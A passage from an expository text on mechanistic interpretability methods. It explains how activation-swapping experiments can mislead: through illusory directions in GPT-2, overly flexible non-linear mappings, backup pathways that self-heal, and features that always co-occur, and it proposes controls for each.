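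Whether the effect is an illusion depends partly on how we use the word. Wu and colleagues rightly regard such a direction as a real fact about the network's causal structure. But the direction's effect is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally uses this layer to track the order of the names. The layer could contain two signals about the order that always cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that every such layer between two communicating parts of the model would need a similar pair.

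Tanyel and Ayvaz generalise the comparison with the whole layer. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of separate parts add up:

effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If the effects in GPT-2's layer added exactly, the rest of the layer would contribute −8 − 46.7, or about −55%. A method that searches for the largest effect will tend to pick one of two such opposing parts. In one small language model that judged film reviews, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of the whole input, instead of maximising its own effect, removed most of the excess.

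A direction may still be useful if copying it has a larger effect than copying the whole state. The direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole stream, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. But this kind of excess means that researchers should not treat a larger effect as stronger evidence, and that they should always report the effect of copying the whole state.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

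A direction is a linear combination of units, but networks may not encode every property linearly. Researchers could also look for a variable with a *non-linear mapping*, which can use any rule to translate activations into an algorithm's variables. They would then swap a variable and translate the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, without limits on the mapping, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

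The two toy networks show how this can happen. The first reads texture directly from *t* and ignores *s*. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that it works like the second, and so computes *u* and compares it with *s*. The researcher can use this mapping:

| Picture | Real activations (*s*, *t*) | Translated variables (*s*, *u*) |
|---|---|---|
| Striped circle | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Striped square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
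| Dotted circle | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Dotted square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The base is a striped circle, so its translated variables are (1, 0). Copying *s* from a square gives (0, 0), which translates back to the activations (0, 0), and the network answers "dotted", as the false hypothesis predicted. The hypothesis also predicts the result of every other swap correctly, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The researcher would conclude that the network uses shape, although its output has a weight of zero on *s*. This error occurs because the mapping changes *t* whenever the researcher believes that only *s* has changed.

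Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its activations layer by layer. A flexible mapping can make the two hard to tell apart, because it can calculate the steps missing from the explanation and make the activations appear to match.

Allowing only linear mappings would rule out the table above, since no linear formula gives *u* from *s* and *t*. It would also miss anything the network encodes non-linearly, so the researcher has to assume something about how the network encodes properties before testing which ones it encodes. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear mapping sometimes reaches a higher interchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy at the task, perhaps because the mapping has learned the task.

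Controls help more than banning non-linear mappings. Saha and colleagues scored how cleanly they could disable one task in their recurrent networks without harming the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The learned linear mapping scored 0.26, mappings trained on shuffled targets scored 0.01, and random mappings with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001. A natural control for a non-linear mapping is to fit it to an untrained network. If it succeeds equally well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced.

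### Backup pathways

Swapping activations can also fail to detect units that the network uses. Suppose a network has two texture units with the same activation and answers "striped" if either is on. For a striped picture, replacing either unit's activation with its value from a dotted picture leaves the answer at "striped", but replacing both changes it. A researcher who tried the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

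In some networks, the second route is inactive until the first one fails. Makelov and colleagues cite work on large language models in which later components take over when researchers disable an earlier one.

Ferry and colleagues found signs of something similar in their transformer and call it self-healing. Changing the activations for a single symbol at an early stage often had only a weak effect. The other symbols of object A were still intact, and later attention layers could use them to repair the change. Early swaps became much more effective when the researchers changed all of the object's symbols together. Doing so made no such difference after the last attention layer, as expected if attention layers make the repair.

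Swapping several components together can reveal effects that single swaps miss, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten components have 1,023 possible groups, and thirty have more than a billion. A failed swap is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows that the chosen activations did not determine the output on their own, but the network may still use them together with others.

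### Contents that always go together

Even a successful swap through a normal pathway can fail to show what the activations represent. In Geiger and colleagues' example, copying L₁ from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if L₁ holds x + y, but also 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 if it holds y + z. Copying from (4, 5, 7) instead would distinguish the two hypotheses, because the result would be 12 if L₁ holds x + y and 13 if it holds y + z.

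Testing more pairs of inputs cannot distinguish two properties that occur together in every input. In the grain store photographs that the network sorts, for example, all the flies, and nothing else, appear as small dark specks. A hidden unit might encode "fly" or "small dark speck". The unit would have the same value for each photograph under either hypothesis, so both hypotheses predict the same output for every swap. If the researcher copies the unit's value from a photograph with a fly to one without, and the answer changes to "fly", the result fits both hypotheses.

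A control can rule out only the alternative interpretations it was designed to separate. Ferry and colleagues' averaging separated "object B" from "this particular symbol" because the same object contains different symbols. It could not separate "object B" from another property that all of object B's symbols have and other objects' symbols lack.

In the grain store, the researcher needs an input that is a speck but not a fly, such as a photograph of a pellet. If copying the unit's activation from this photograph also makes the network answer "fly", the unit responds to specks, and the later layers use its signal to identify flies. Neander and Millikan could accept that result and still disagree about whether the unit misrepresented the pellet, because no swap can settle which standard of correctness applies to its signal.
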